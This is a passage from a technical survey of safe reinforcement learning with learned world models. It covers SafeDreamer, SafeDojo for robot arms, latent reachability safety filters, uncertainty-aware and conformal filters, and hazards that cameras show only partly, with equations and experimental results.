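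With $L = 1{,}000$, $H = 15$ and $b = 2$, the predicted costs of a sequence must total less than 0.03, ignoring discounting, so a single likely violation within the next 15 steps rules it out. The planner is therefore much stricter than an average of two violations per episode suggests, and works rather like a shield that also searches for good alternatives.

The check covers only the first fifteen steps, so the second version of SafeDreamer ranks the accepted sequences by $\hat J - \lambda \hat J_C$, where $\hat J_C$ includes the critic's estimate of later costs. As in Safe SLAC, the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the violations in real episodes. With the listed settings, one violation above the limit raises $\lambda$ to its maximum of 0.1.

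Planning takes time at every step, so the third version trains a policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps and lets it act directly. Let $\Delta = \hat J_C - b$ be the predicted excess cost. While the constraint is active, the algorithm subtracts

$$\lambda\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$$

from the policy's objective and then raises $\lambda$ by $\mu\Delta$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ and the excess is 2, the penalty is 3 and $\lambda$ rises to 2.5. The squared term penalises a large excess immediately, which reduces the lag of an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The excess is a prediction, though, and this version takes no worst case over several models. Its protection against model error comes from the low limit and from new experience.

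### Results on Safety-Gymnasium and on race tracks

The main experiment covered five image tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. After two million training steps, the third version's safety costs were 94.3% lower than LAMBDA's and its reward was similar, averaged over five runs. The reward matters because a robot could avoid all violations in these tasks by never moving.

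Huang and colleagues also lowered the limit for LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from 25 to 2. This makes the comparison fairer, but As and colleagues had tuned LAMBDA for the higher limit and recommend new settings for other safety tasks. Some of the difference may also come from SafeDreamer's better world model, since SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3 and LAMBDA uses an older version of Dreamer.

One baseline planned with the exact simulator instead of a learned model, evaluating 150 sequences of 15 steps without any critics. It had difficulty staying safe in PointButton1, where the obstacles move, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a cost critic.

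None of the three versions was best on every task. In PointButton1, the first version got more reward than the trained policy, probably because it could respond to moving obstacles as they approached. In PointPush1, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly, a technique the planners rarely found.

Huang and colleagues also tested the trained policy on two racing tasks with images of 64 by 64 pixels:

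| Task | What it should avoid | DreamerV3, reward / cost | SafeDreamer, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | Skidding wheels | 775.1 / 580.1 | 763.1 / 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | Obstacles and fences | 32.2 / 56.36 | 25.3 / 0.43 |

Avoiding skids reduced the reward by less than 2%, while avoiding obstacles reduced it by about a fifth. The Car-Racing episodes averaged 0.04 skidding steps, so at most 4% of them contained a skid. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, but still had an average cost of 2.2 for collisions and leaving the road. It had trained on the same road, with other cars in random positions.

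Further tests varied the world model. When the model was not trained to reconstruct its observations, the cost in PointGoal1 did not fall. In PointGoal2, a larger latent reduced the cost. Both results suggest that the policy can avoid only hazards that the latent represents well.

### Robot arms trained in imagined video

*SafeDojo* applies the approach to vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Its world model is an adapted video generator. The policy proposes eight control steps at a time, the world model generates the corresponding video frames, and the policy continues from there. One network scores the frames for progress on the task. Another uses the current latent and the proposed actions to estimate the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle.

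For each starting image and instruction, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$ and cost $c_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the group's averages, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ its standard deviations, and $\eta$ the Lagrange multiplier. Training makes the actions of high-scoring attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts collide equally badly, the cost term is zero and gives the policy no reason to change.

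The cost of an attempt is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, and the group's average cost should not exceed 0.2. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 0.19, so the limit allows short collisions. According to the paper, meeting the limit in the model does not prove that the robot meets the original constraint.

Each world model was trained on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of which included collisions. People supplied 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to adapt the system to a real arm. The real arm could train without collisions only because the simulator supplied them, along with their labels.

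The simulated benchmark has 16 tasks at each of two levels. Level I places obstacles near the target object, and Level II places them further away but in the robot's path. All training took place on Level I. The real experiment had five tasks with ten trials each. The figures are percentages of all episodes or trials, and "safely" means completed without touching an obstacle:

| Method | Level I, completed / safely | Level I, no collision | Level II, completed safely | Real robot, completed / safely |
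|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, trained on demonstrations | 52.1 / 39.0 | 63.9 | 43.4 | 20 / 10 |
| AEGIS, a safety filter | 32.4 / 28.5 | 81.5 | 30.5 | 18 / 16 |
| SafeVLA, model-free with a cost limit | 54.3 / 45.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| WMPO, world model without a cost | 60.6 / 44.9 | 64.4 | 46.1 | 52 / 18 |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5 / 53.3 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 76 / 70 |

*SafeDojo* compares less well on the share of episodes without a collision, averaged here from the per-task results, than on safe completions. On Level I, it avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA and much less often than the safety filter, although the filter completed far fewer tasks. *SafeDojo*'s lead over SafeVLA in safe completions comes mostly from completing more tasks. On Level II, the two were nearly equal in safe completions.

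The result also depends on the multiplier's starting value. On one simulated task, the robot completed 38% of episodes safely with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier during training, but it makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, which leaves little time to correct a poor starting value.

On the real arms, the policy completed 38 of 50 trials and touched the obstacle in 3 of those 38. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but without a safety cost, completed 33 and touched the obstacle in 22 of them. The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, even with ten trials per task. These figures do not include obstacle contacts in trials that the arm failed to complete.

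## Robot safety filters learned from camera images

The robot arms in *SafeDojo* had to avoid touching obstacles, a rule that a simulator can check automatically. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies failures that are much harder to define. For example, a robot can spill sweets by lifting an open bag by the wrong end, make coffee overflow by pouring too fast, or bring down other dishes by pulling a mug too quickly from a full cupboard.

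Anyone can see from a picture that sweets are lying on the table. But a designer would need the position of every sweet, including those hidden in the bag, to write this failure as a formula. Predicting it would also require equations for how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect one another. Nakamura and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult even if the robot could measure everything. Learning the environment model only saved people a few minutes of work in He and colleagues' grid world, but there is no adequate handcrafted model for the bag of sweets.

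To prevent a spill, a safety filter also has to recognise when one has become unavoidable, while all the sweets are still in the bag. If the robot has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out even if it stops immediately.

### The safety value

Nakamura and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. It starts with a failure margin $\ell(s)$, a number that is negative if state $s$ is a failure. For the cliff car, the margin can be the number of free cells between the car and the edge, and a negative number once the car is over the edge.

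The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the agent acts as safely as it can. With dynamics $f$, it satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

The agent picks the action with the best future, and the minimum keeps the value at the worst moment of that future, so a later return to safety cannot cancel out a failure. The safe set contains all states with $V(s) \ge 0$. The calculation also produces a backup policy, which always chooses the action whose next state has the highest value.

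Suppose the car again changes its speed by at most 1 per step and then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 3 with two free cells, it brakes to speed 2 and has no cells left, then brakes to speed 1 and ends up one cell over the edge. The margins are 2, 0 and −1, so the value is −1. With three free cells, the margins are 3, 1 and 0, so the value is 0 and the car is just safe. The finite-state shield has the same boundary.

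The equation is awkward for reinforcement learning because it has more than one solution. If no margin is below −100, for example, a value of −100 for every state also satisfies it. Researchers therefore add a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

Each update now shrinks the difference between any two guesses, so learning can converge to a single solution (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey). According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), one can read $\gamma$ as the probability that an episode continues, and the solution approaches the original value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

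If $\gamma$ is too low, the value can have the wrong sign. In each of these states, the car is certain to go one cell over the edge even if it brakes fully:

| Speed | Free cells | Exact value | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.61 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | −0.05 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 9 | −1 | 0.86 | −1.00 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall four steps away counts for less than the nine cells still free, so the car appears safe even though it cannot avoid the fall. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) raises $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 while training its robot filters. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the boundary of the safe set exact.

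### Learning the value from images

Engineers traditionally calculate $V$ on a grid, which is hopeless for a latent with hundreds of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues replace each part of the calculation with a neural network. An encoder and a transition model take the place of the state and its dynamics, and a classifier learns the margin from images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. For a latent $z$, the classifier's loss is

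$$\max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) \ \text{ if safe}, \qquad \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z)) \ \text{ if unsafe}.$$

Training pushes the scores of safe images above $\delta$ and those of unsafe images below $-\delta$. It does not make the score proportional to a distance, so a score of 0.3 does not represent a physical margin such as 0.3 centimetres.

The value and the backup policy then learn entirely inside the finished world model:

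1. The program encodes a randomly chosen recorded image, so that every imagined sequence starts from a realistic latent.
2. The world model predicts what follows from a series of actions. In the first experiment, Nakamura and colleagues stop after 25 steps to limit the build-up of errors.
3. A critic network adjusts its estimate of $V$ towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation.
4. For robots with continuous actions, a second network learns to choose the actions with the highest value. It becomes the backup policy.

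While the robot operates, the filter predicts only one step ahead. It allows the proposed action if the value $V$ of the predicted latent is above a small threshold, and otherwise the backup policy acts. Latent shielding simulates many futures before every decision, whereas this filter does the long look-ahead in training and stores the result in $V$. Like RECREG, it assumes that the backup policy takes over after the proposed action.

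If the world model is stochastic, the filter averages the value over the possible next latents. An action with a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1 averages 0.8 and easily passes the filter. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several samples instead.

People supply only the safety labels, but a new safety rule requires new labels and a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to avoid this with a single filter that takes a sentence stating the rule as input.

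### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that moved at a constant 1 m/s and had to steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car's tightest turn had a radius of 0.8 metres, so it had to turn early. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, each with 128 by 128 pixel images and the car's heading. This problem has only three state variables, so Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the exact safe set on a grid.

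The filter misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter trained identically on the true state and dynamics. Most of its errors were false alarms. From 250 starting states in which a perfect controller would stay safe, the image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the policy with full information 246 times. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The missing data made the filter more cautious in this case, but it can also have the opposite effect.

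In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have ruled out the task. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent with a penalty for toppled blocks. As a baseline, Nakamura and colleagues trained a safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues in the same world model. Each method had 50 attempts:

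| Method | Completed safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled a block in 18 attempts without a filter and in 10 with the new filter. Chance could account for part of this difference. The new filter was hardly safer than the stricter critic, but it let the robot finish its task. The results cover only one threshold for the new filter, so they do not show that it is less sensitive to the threshold than the critic is.

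In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14 of 28, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the toppled blocks only at the end of the sequence.

In the bag of sweets experiment, the researchers used a real Franka arm with two cameras and a world model built on DINOv2, an existing image encoder. The latent consisted of 256 image patches with 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers. Of the 1,300 training recordings, 1,000 were of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. People labelled the failures.

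To get a task policy that would reliably cause spills, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing could fall out. On open bags, the resulting policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the worst emptied 24% of the bag. A policy trained on good demonstrations dropped one sweet in 15 attempts with the filter and one in 15 without it. The reduction in spills is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few attempts.

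The same filter could override a person steering the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp pull on the closed end and slowed side-to-side movements, but did not interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

Finally, the researchers changed the scene and replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags in two new colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of them, the filter started to intervene before any sweets fell out, but too late to prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

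### How a world model imagines an escape

Seo and colleagues use another simulated car to show how a lack of data can make a filter underestimate danger. The training data contained no recordings of the car entering a rectangular hazard. The world model predicted that if the car drove into the hazard, it would jump out and reappear in a safe place.

This kind of error is especially harmful because the safety value is a maximum over all actions. Wrongly predicting an escape for a single action is enough to make a doomed state look safe, and the backup policy may choose that action. The policy that learned to brake too late for the cliff exploited the same kind of error.

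Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call such predictions hallucinations, meaning that they look plausible but do not match what really happens. They describe three forms:

- **Perceptual.** The encoder and decoder already get the present scene wrong. For example, they may reproduce an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data.
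- **Ignored action.** The prediction hardly depends on the chosen action. For a safety filter this would be fatal, because braking and accelerating would seem to lead to the same future.
- **Diverging scene.** The model predicts an impossible event, such as a ball in the video game *Pong* jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks from a dataset with 427 hours of video. They tested three signals that warn of poor predictions and need no labels. The first is how much a predicted latent changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts while the model is still refining it, and the third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out video sequences, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with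 prediction quality.

The errors were concentrated in situations with little training data, which supports Hansen and Wang's view that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. On ten new tasks, the pretrained model's predictions were far worse than repeating the last frame, but they were better than that baseline after further training on 50 recordings per task. The encoder and decoder had to be retrained on the new scenes along with the transition model.

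One way to collect those recordings was to choose the actions with the highest warning signal from the model. A safety filter does nearly the opposite, and using this method on a real robot would require separate safeguards. Hansen and Wang used only simulated tasks and measured prediction quality and task performance, but not safety failures. The high correlation therefore shows that hallucinations are often detectable, but not that a filter would detect the dangerous ones in time.

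### Treating uncertain actions as unsafe

UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, treats a very uncertain prediction as a failure. The researchers train five or ten additional networks to predict the next latent from the same data. The networks start with different weights, so their predictions tend to differ unless there is enough data for training to make them agree.

Disagreement has to be separated from ordinary chance. If the car's controls sometimes stick, every network should predict a wide range of positions, and this alone is no sign of missing data. UNISafe measures how much more spread out the combined prediction is than the individual ones. For two networks that predict the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the measure becomes

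$$u = -\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}.$$

Suppose two networks predict that the car will stop 8 and 12 metres from the edge. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, $u$ is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 4 metres, the predictions largely overlap and $u$ is 0.12.

An action counts as a failure if $u$ exceeds a fixed threshold $\epsilon$, which Seo and colleagues set so that familiar actions rarely exceed it. The new margin is

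$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The filter therefore also avoids states from which every continuation leads to failure or into the unknown, and an imagined jump out of a hazard no longer counts as an escape if the networks disagree about it.

In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. The filter without an uncertainty measure classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of cases and the other filter in 63%. In a related test with 500 random drives, the two filters were equally accurate, so the uncertainty measure mattered only when data were scarce.

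A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers used two task policies, a DreamerV3 agent and a diffusion policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The figures are percentages of attempts completed safely, failed and unfinished:

| Version and task policy | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
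|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, DreamerV3 | 58 / 41 / 1 | 68 / 30 / 1 | 72 / 20 / 8 |
| Normal, diffusion | 52 / 44 / 4 | 42 / 51 / 7 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| Hard, DreamerV3 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Hard, diffusion | 17 / 58 / 25 | 18 / 62 / 20 | 38 / 31 / 31 |

With the diffusion policy, the filter without an uncertainty measure led to more failures than no filter. This is consistent with its backup policy sometimes choosing actions whose safety it overestimated. UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row but often left the task unfinished. In the first row, UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the other filter.

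The researchers tested the filters on a real robot playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it collapse. They replayed 50 recorded movements that had brought the tower down. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe. The training data included only 90 collapses, far fewer than the number of ways a tower can fall.

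If even the backup policy's action is too uncertain, UNISafe can stop the robot and ask for human help. Stopping is sensible for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but a car at full speed can't just stop and wait for help. Seo and colleagues also stress that familiar predictions can still be wrong. The networks can all make the same mistake, as LAMBDA's five models can.

### Errors that show only after the action

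Cao and Bansal (2026) test this case in *When World Models Lie*. Their simulated car enters a slippery area in which it moves one and a half times as fast as in the training data. Its positions and steering actions are familiar, so the networks in UNISafe make similar predictions and the measured uncertainty hardly changes. The car collides with an obstacle. No analysis of the training data could have revealed the change, but after one step in the slippery area, the camera shows that the car has moved further than predicted.

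Cao and Bansal use this difference between prediction and observation to adjust the filter's caution. At each step, the filter measures the distance $e_t$ between the predicted latent and the one inferred from the new image, and calculates a radius $q$ from the errors so far. It then searches all latents within this radius of its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value. If the predicted latent has a safety value of 3 and the value falls by 1 per unit of distance, a radius of 1 gives a worst case of 2, and the filter allows the action. If large errors have raised the radius to 3.5, the worst case is −0.5, and the backup policy takes over.

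The radius follows a rule called adaptive conformal inference. It is the level that a share $\alpha_t$ of past errors exceeds, and after each step this share changes to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. With the settings in the experiments, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a surprise lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a good prediction raises it by 0.01. The rule thus aims for one surprise in every five steps. An upper limit on the radius, calculated from earlier recordings, prevents the search from reaching meaningless latents. The filter starts at this limit and relaxes if its predictions prove accurate.

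In the slippery area, the errors rose at once, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also compared their filter with ACoFi, which adapts its safety threshold when the critic's estimate differs from the target used to train it. That difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery area, because the estimate and the target relied on the same wrong model.

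In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Without added disturbances, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a similar success rate. Further tests disturbed the predictions by delaying the images or changing the time step that the model assumed. In these tests, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because the networks disagreed so frequently that the backup policy kept taking over. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter by Nakamura and colleagues.

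The hardware test used a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed movements under each of three conditions, with four different filters, which makes 480 runs:

| Condition | Failed movements that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | Many with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with the other two |
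| Images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second | At least twice as many with the new filter as with any other |

UNISafe could respond to the forceful throw because the action itself was unfamiliar. The delayed images looked normal, and only the comparison with the predictions revealed the problem. Searching for the worst case raised the total computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice that of the other filters but within the 67 milliseconds available.

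Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over a run of $T$ steps, the share of such steps is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. The designer chooses $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ when setting the upper limit on the radius. In the hardware test both were 0.25, so for a run of 100 steps, about seven seconds, the theorem promises with 75% probability that no more than 62% of the errors exceed the radius. This is very weak, and it concerns prediction errors, not spilled tomatoes. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the earlier recordings, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

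Reacting to an error can also be too late, as it was for the cliff car on the wet road. Unlike Fulton and Platzer's monitor, this filter takes earlier errors into account, so a brake test on an empty road could help. But if the car brakes in only one step out of twenty, the radius can settle below the braking errors, because the rule allows a surprise in one step out of five.

The prediction error also depends on what information the encoder keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder can map a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent, in which case the filter has to treat them alike and comparing the prediction with the observation may not show any error.

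## When the learned representation omits the hazard

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measures how much a safety filter loses when its encoder gives safe and unsafe situations the same latent. In the test, a planner steers a ball along a U-shaped corridor to a goal in a simulated maze. In every episode, a block stands in one of the corridor's seven cells. The encoder receives two successive 64-by-64-pixel images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show where the block is.

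The filter checks one action at a time, and each action consists of five pushes. If it rejects the action, a hand-written backup policy brakes the ball. The researchers call an action a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the five pushes or while braking afterwards. The simulator labels each recorded action by this rule.

### One latent, one decision

Let $E$ be the encoder and $r(z,a)$ the filter's decision about action $a$ at latent $z$. If two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ have the same latent, then

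$$r(E(o_1),a) = r(E(o_2),a)$$

for every action, simply because the filter has the same inputs both times.

Suppose the ball rolls to the right at the same speed in two scenes, with the block just ahead of it in the first and behind it in the second. A push to the right is hazardous only in the first scene. If the encoder omits the block, the filter must accept both pushes or reject both, so it is wrong in one of the scenes. A better classifier cannot fix this, because the information is missing from its input. A different encoder could recover the block from the images, but no encoder could help if the observations were identical.

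### Counting the safe actions a filter must reject

Latents are continuous, so two recorded images almost never produce the same one. The researchers therefore group similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins, and call each cluster-bin pair a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose the recordings fill only two cells:

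| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 |

The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must reject cell B, which contains 40 of the 100 safe actions. It can accept all of cell A, so it doesn't have to reject any other safe actions.

The proof for any number of cells is the same. Let cell $j$ contain $s_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards. The filter has to reject every cell with at least one hazard, so the share of safe actions it rejects is at least

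$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} s_j}{\sum_j s_j},$$

which is the overlap. A filter that rejects exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

The result depends on the size of the cells. For the best latent in the experiment, the overlap was about 53% with 50 clusters, 45% with 100 and 37% with 200. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero even for a useless latent. The overlap can therefore rank latents only when they are split into the same number of clusters. It also doesn't limit how well a trained classifier can perform, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The planner's own latent had an overlap of 96% to 97%, yet a filter trained on it rejected only 30% of the safe actions.

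### A 2% limit that holds for any latent

The trained filters give each action a risk score and reject the action if its score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using hazards held out from training. If there are $n$ such hazards and the filter may accept a share $\delta$ of new ones, let $k$ be $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores.

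The researchers used 598 hazards and a limit of 2%, which makes $k = 11$. When a new hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the joint ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest 11, so the probability of a miss is

$$\frac{11}{599} \approx 1.8\%.$$

This argument holds regardless of the quality of the latent. If an encoder turns every image into the same latent and the classifier gives every action the same score, the threshold equals that score and the filter rejects every action. The filter meets the 2% limit, but the ball makes no progress. A good latent lets the filter meet the limit while rejecting fewer safe actions.

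The argument requires the researchers to fix the encoder and the classifier before calibration. It also requires the old and new hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. A 2% limit requires at least 49 recorded hazards, which are easy to collect in a simulated maze but may not be on a real robot.

The 1.8% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. They have only one, and the threshold it gives may be too lenient. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the filter's true miss rate has about a 35% chance of being above 2% and about a 3% chance of being above 3%.

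The limit also applies to each hazard rather than to a whole episode. If the planner proposes 20 hazards in an episode and the filter misses each independently with a probability of 2%, the filter has a 33% chance of accepting at least one. Finally, the limit is an average over different kinds of hazard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block and the rest involve walls. A filter that accepts 15 of the block hazards and 3 of the wall hazards has an overall miss rate of 1.8%, even though it misses 15% of the block hazards.

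### Where the safety labels enter

The maze experiment compares three existing designs. In the first, the world model learns without safety labels and a classifier works on its latent. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the labels, much as in latent shielding. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone, and the world model stays as it is. The planner is the same in all three cases, and the researchers calibrated each filter to a limit of 2%:

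| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters miss about 2% of hazards, as the theory predicts, but the filter on the planner's latent misses far more of those that involve the block because it does not distinguish between block positions. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, chosen so that the same action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

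The planner's encoder learns to make the next latent predictable and to let another network infer which action the ball took. A stationary block matters little for either task unless the ball hits it, which is probably why the encoder leaves it out.

Adding the labels to the world model's training hardly helped, but this result comes from a single training run with one weighting of the labels. The separate encoder also has a different architecture and a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, so its advantage may not come only from where the labels are used in training. The classifier's performance also depends on more than the information in its input. When the same small classifier received the simulator's full state, including the position of the block, it rejected 26% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. A latent trained on the labels may be easier for a small classifier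 to use.

The researchers then ran the planner for 150 episodes with each filter. The goal was reachable in 109 of them. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and the contacts fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer contacts, with totals of 4% for one and 1% for the other, but they left the ball stranded in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

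The 2% limit does not apply to these runs because the calibration hazards came from random actions. The planner chooses its actions to reach a goal, so it may encounter different kinds of hazards. The comparison also covers only one maze and one world model.

### Hazards that a camera shows only partly

The block was visible in the images, whereas *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* examines hazards that a camera shows too late or hardly at all.

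In the first experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax get hotter than 72°C. The task policy leaves the pan where it is, so the safety filter has to lift it in time. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

The researchers call this an estimation gap, because the observation does not reveal whether the present state is safe. They measure it by how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

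$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines whether the state is safe. They estimated 0.22 for the colour images and 0.80 for the infrared ones. A classifier could still label 87% of the colour images correctly, because most of them showed safe states. When the safe and unsafe classes were weighted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

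In one simulation, a filter misjudged such a hazard. A car starts in a hot area and must leave before it overheats, but the colour images do not show that it has burnt until it has left. The backup policy trained on these images learned to stop inside the hot area, where the car overheated but no image showed the failure. When trained on infrared images instead, the policy learned to drive out.

In the wax experiment, the infrared camera was needed only during training. The researchers trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its encoder still contained little information about the current temperature (a score of 0.15). Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it did so earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter that used both cameras. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating,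 but not when lifting is necessary.

The second experiment concerns a prediction gap, where a camera shows a failure once it has happened but gives too little warning. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. Using colour images alone, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. When it also used readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

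Here the remedy was conformal calibration, with those 50 spills and a limit of 12%. The camera-only filter had to reject any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with the touch sensor could allow up to 24%. In 50 new trials with each kind of bottle, the arm poured as follows:

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle, should not pour | 14% | 14% |
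| Empty bottle, may pour | 18% | 60% |

As in the maze, calibration gave both filters about the same miss rate, but the filter with less information had to reject more safe movements to reach it. The miss rate is also quite uncertain because there were only 50 spills to calibrate on. Under the same assumptions as before, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 20%.

### A margin for model error

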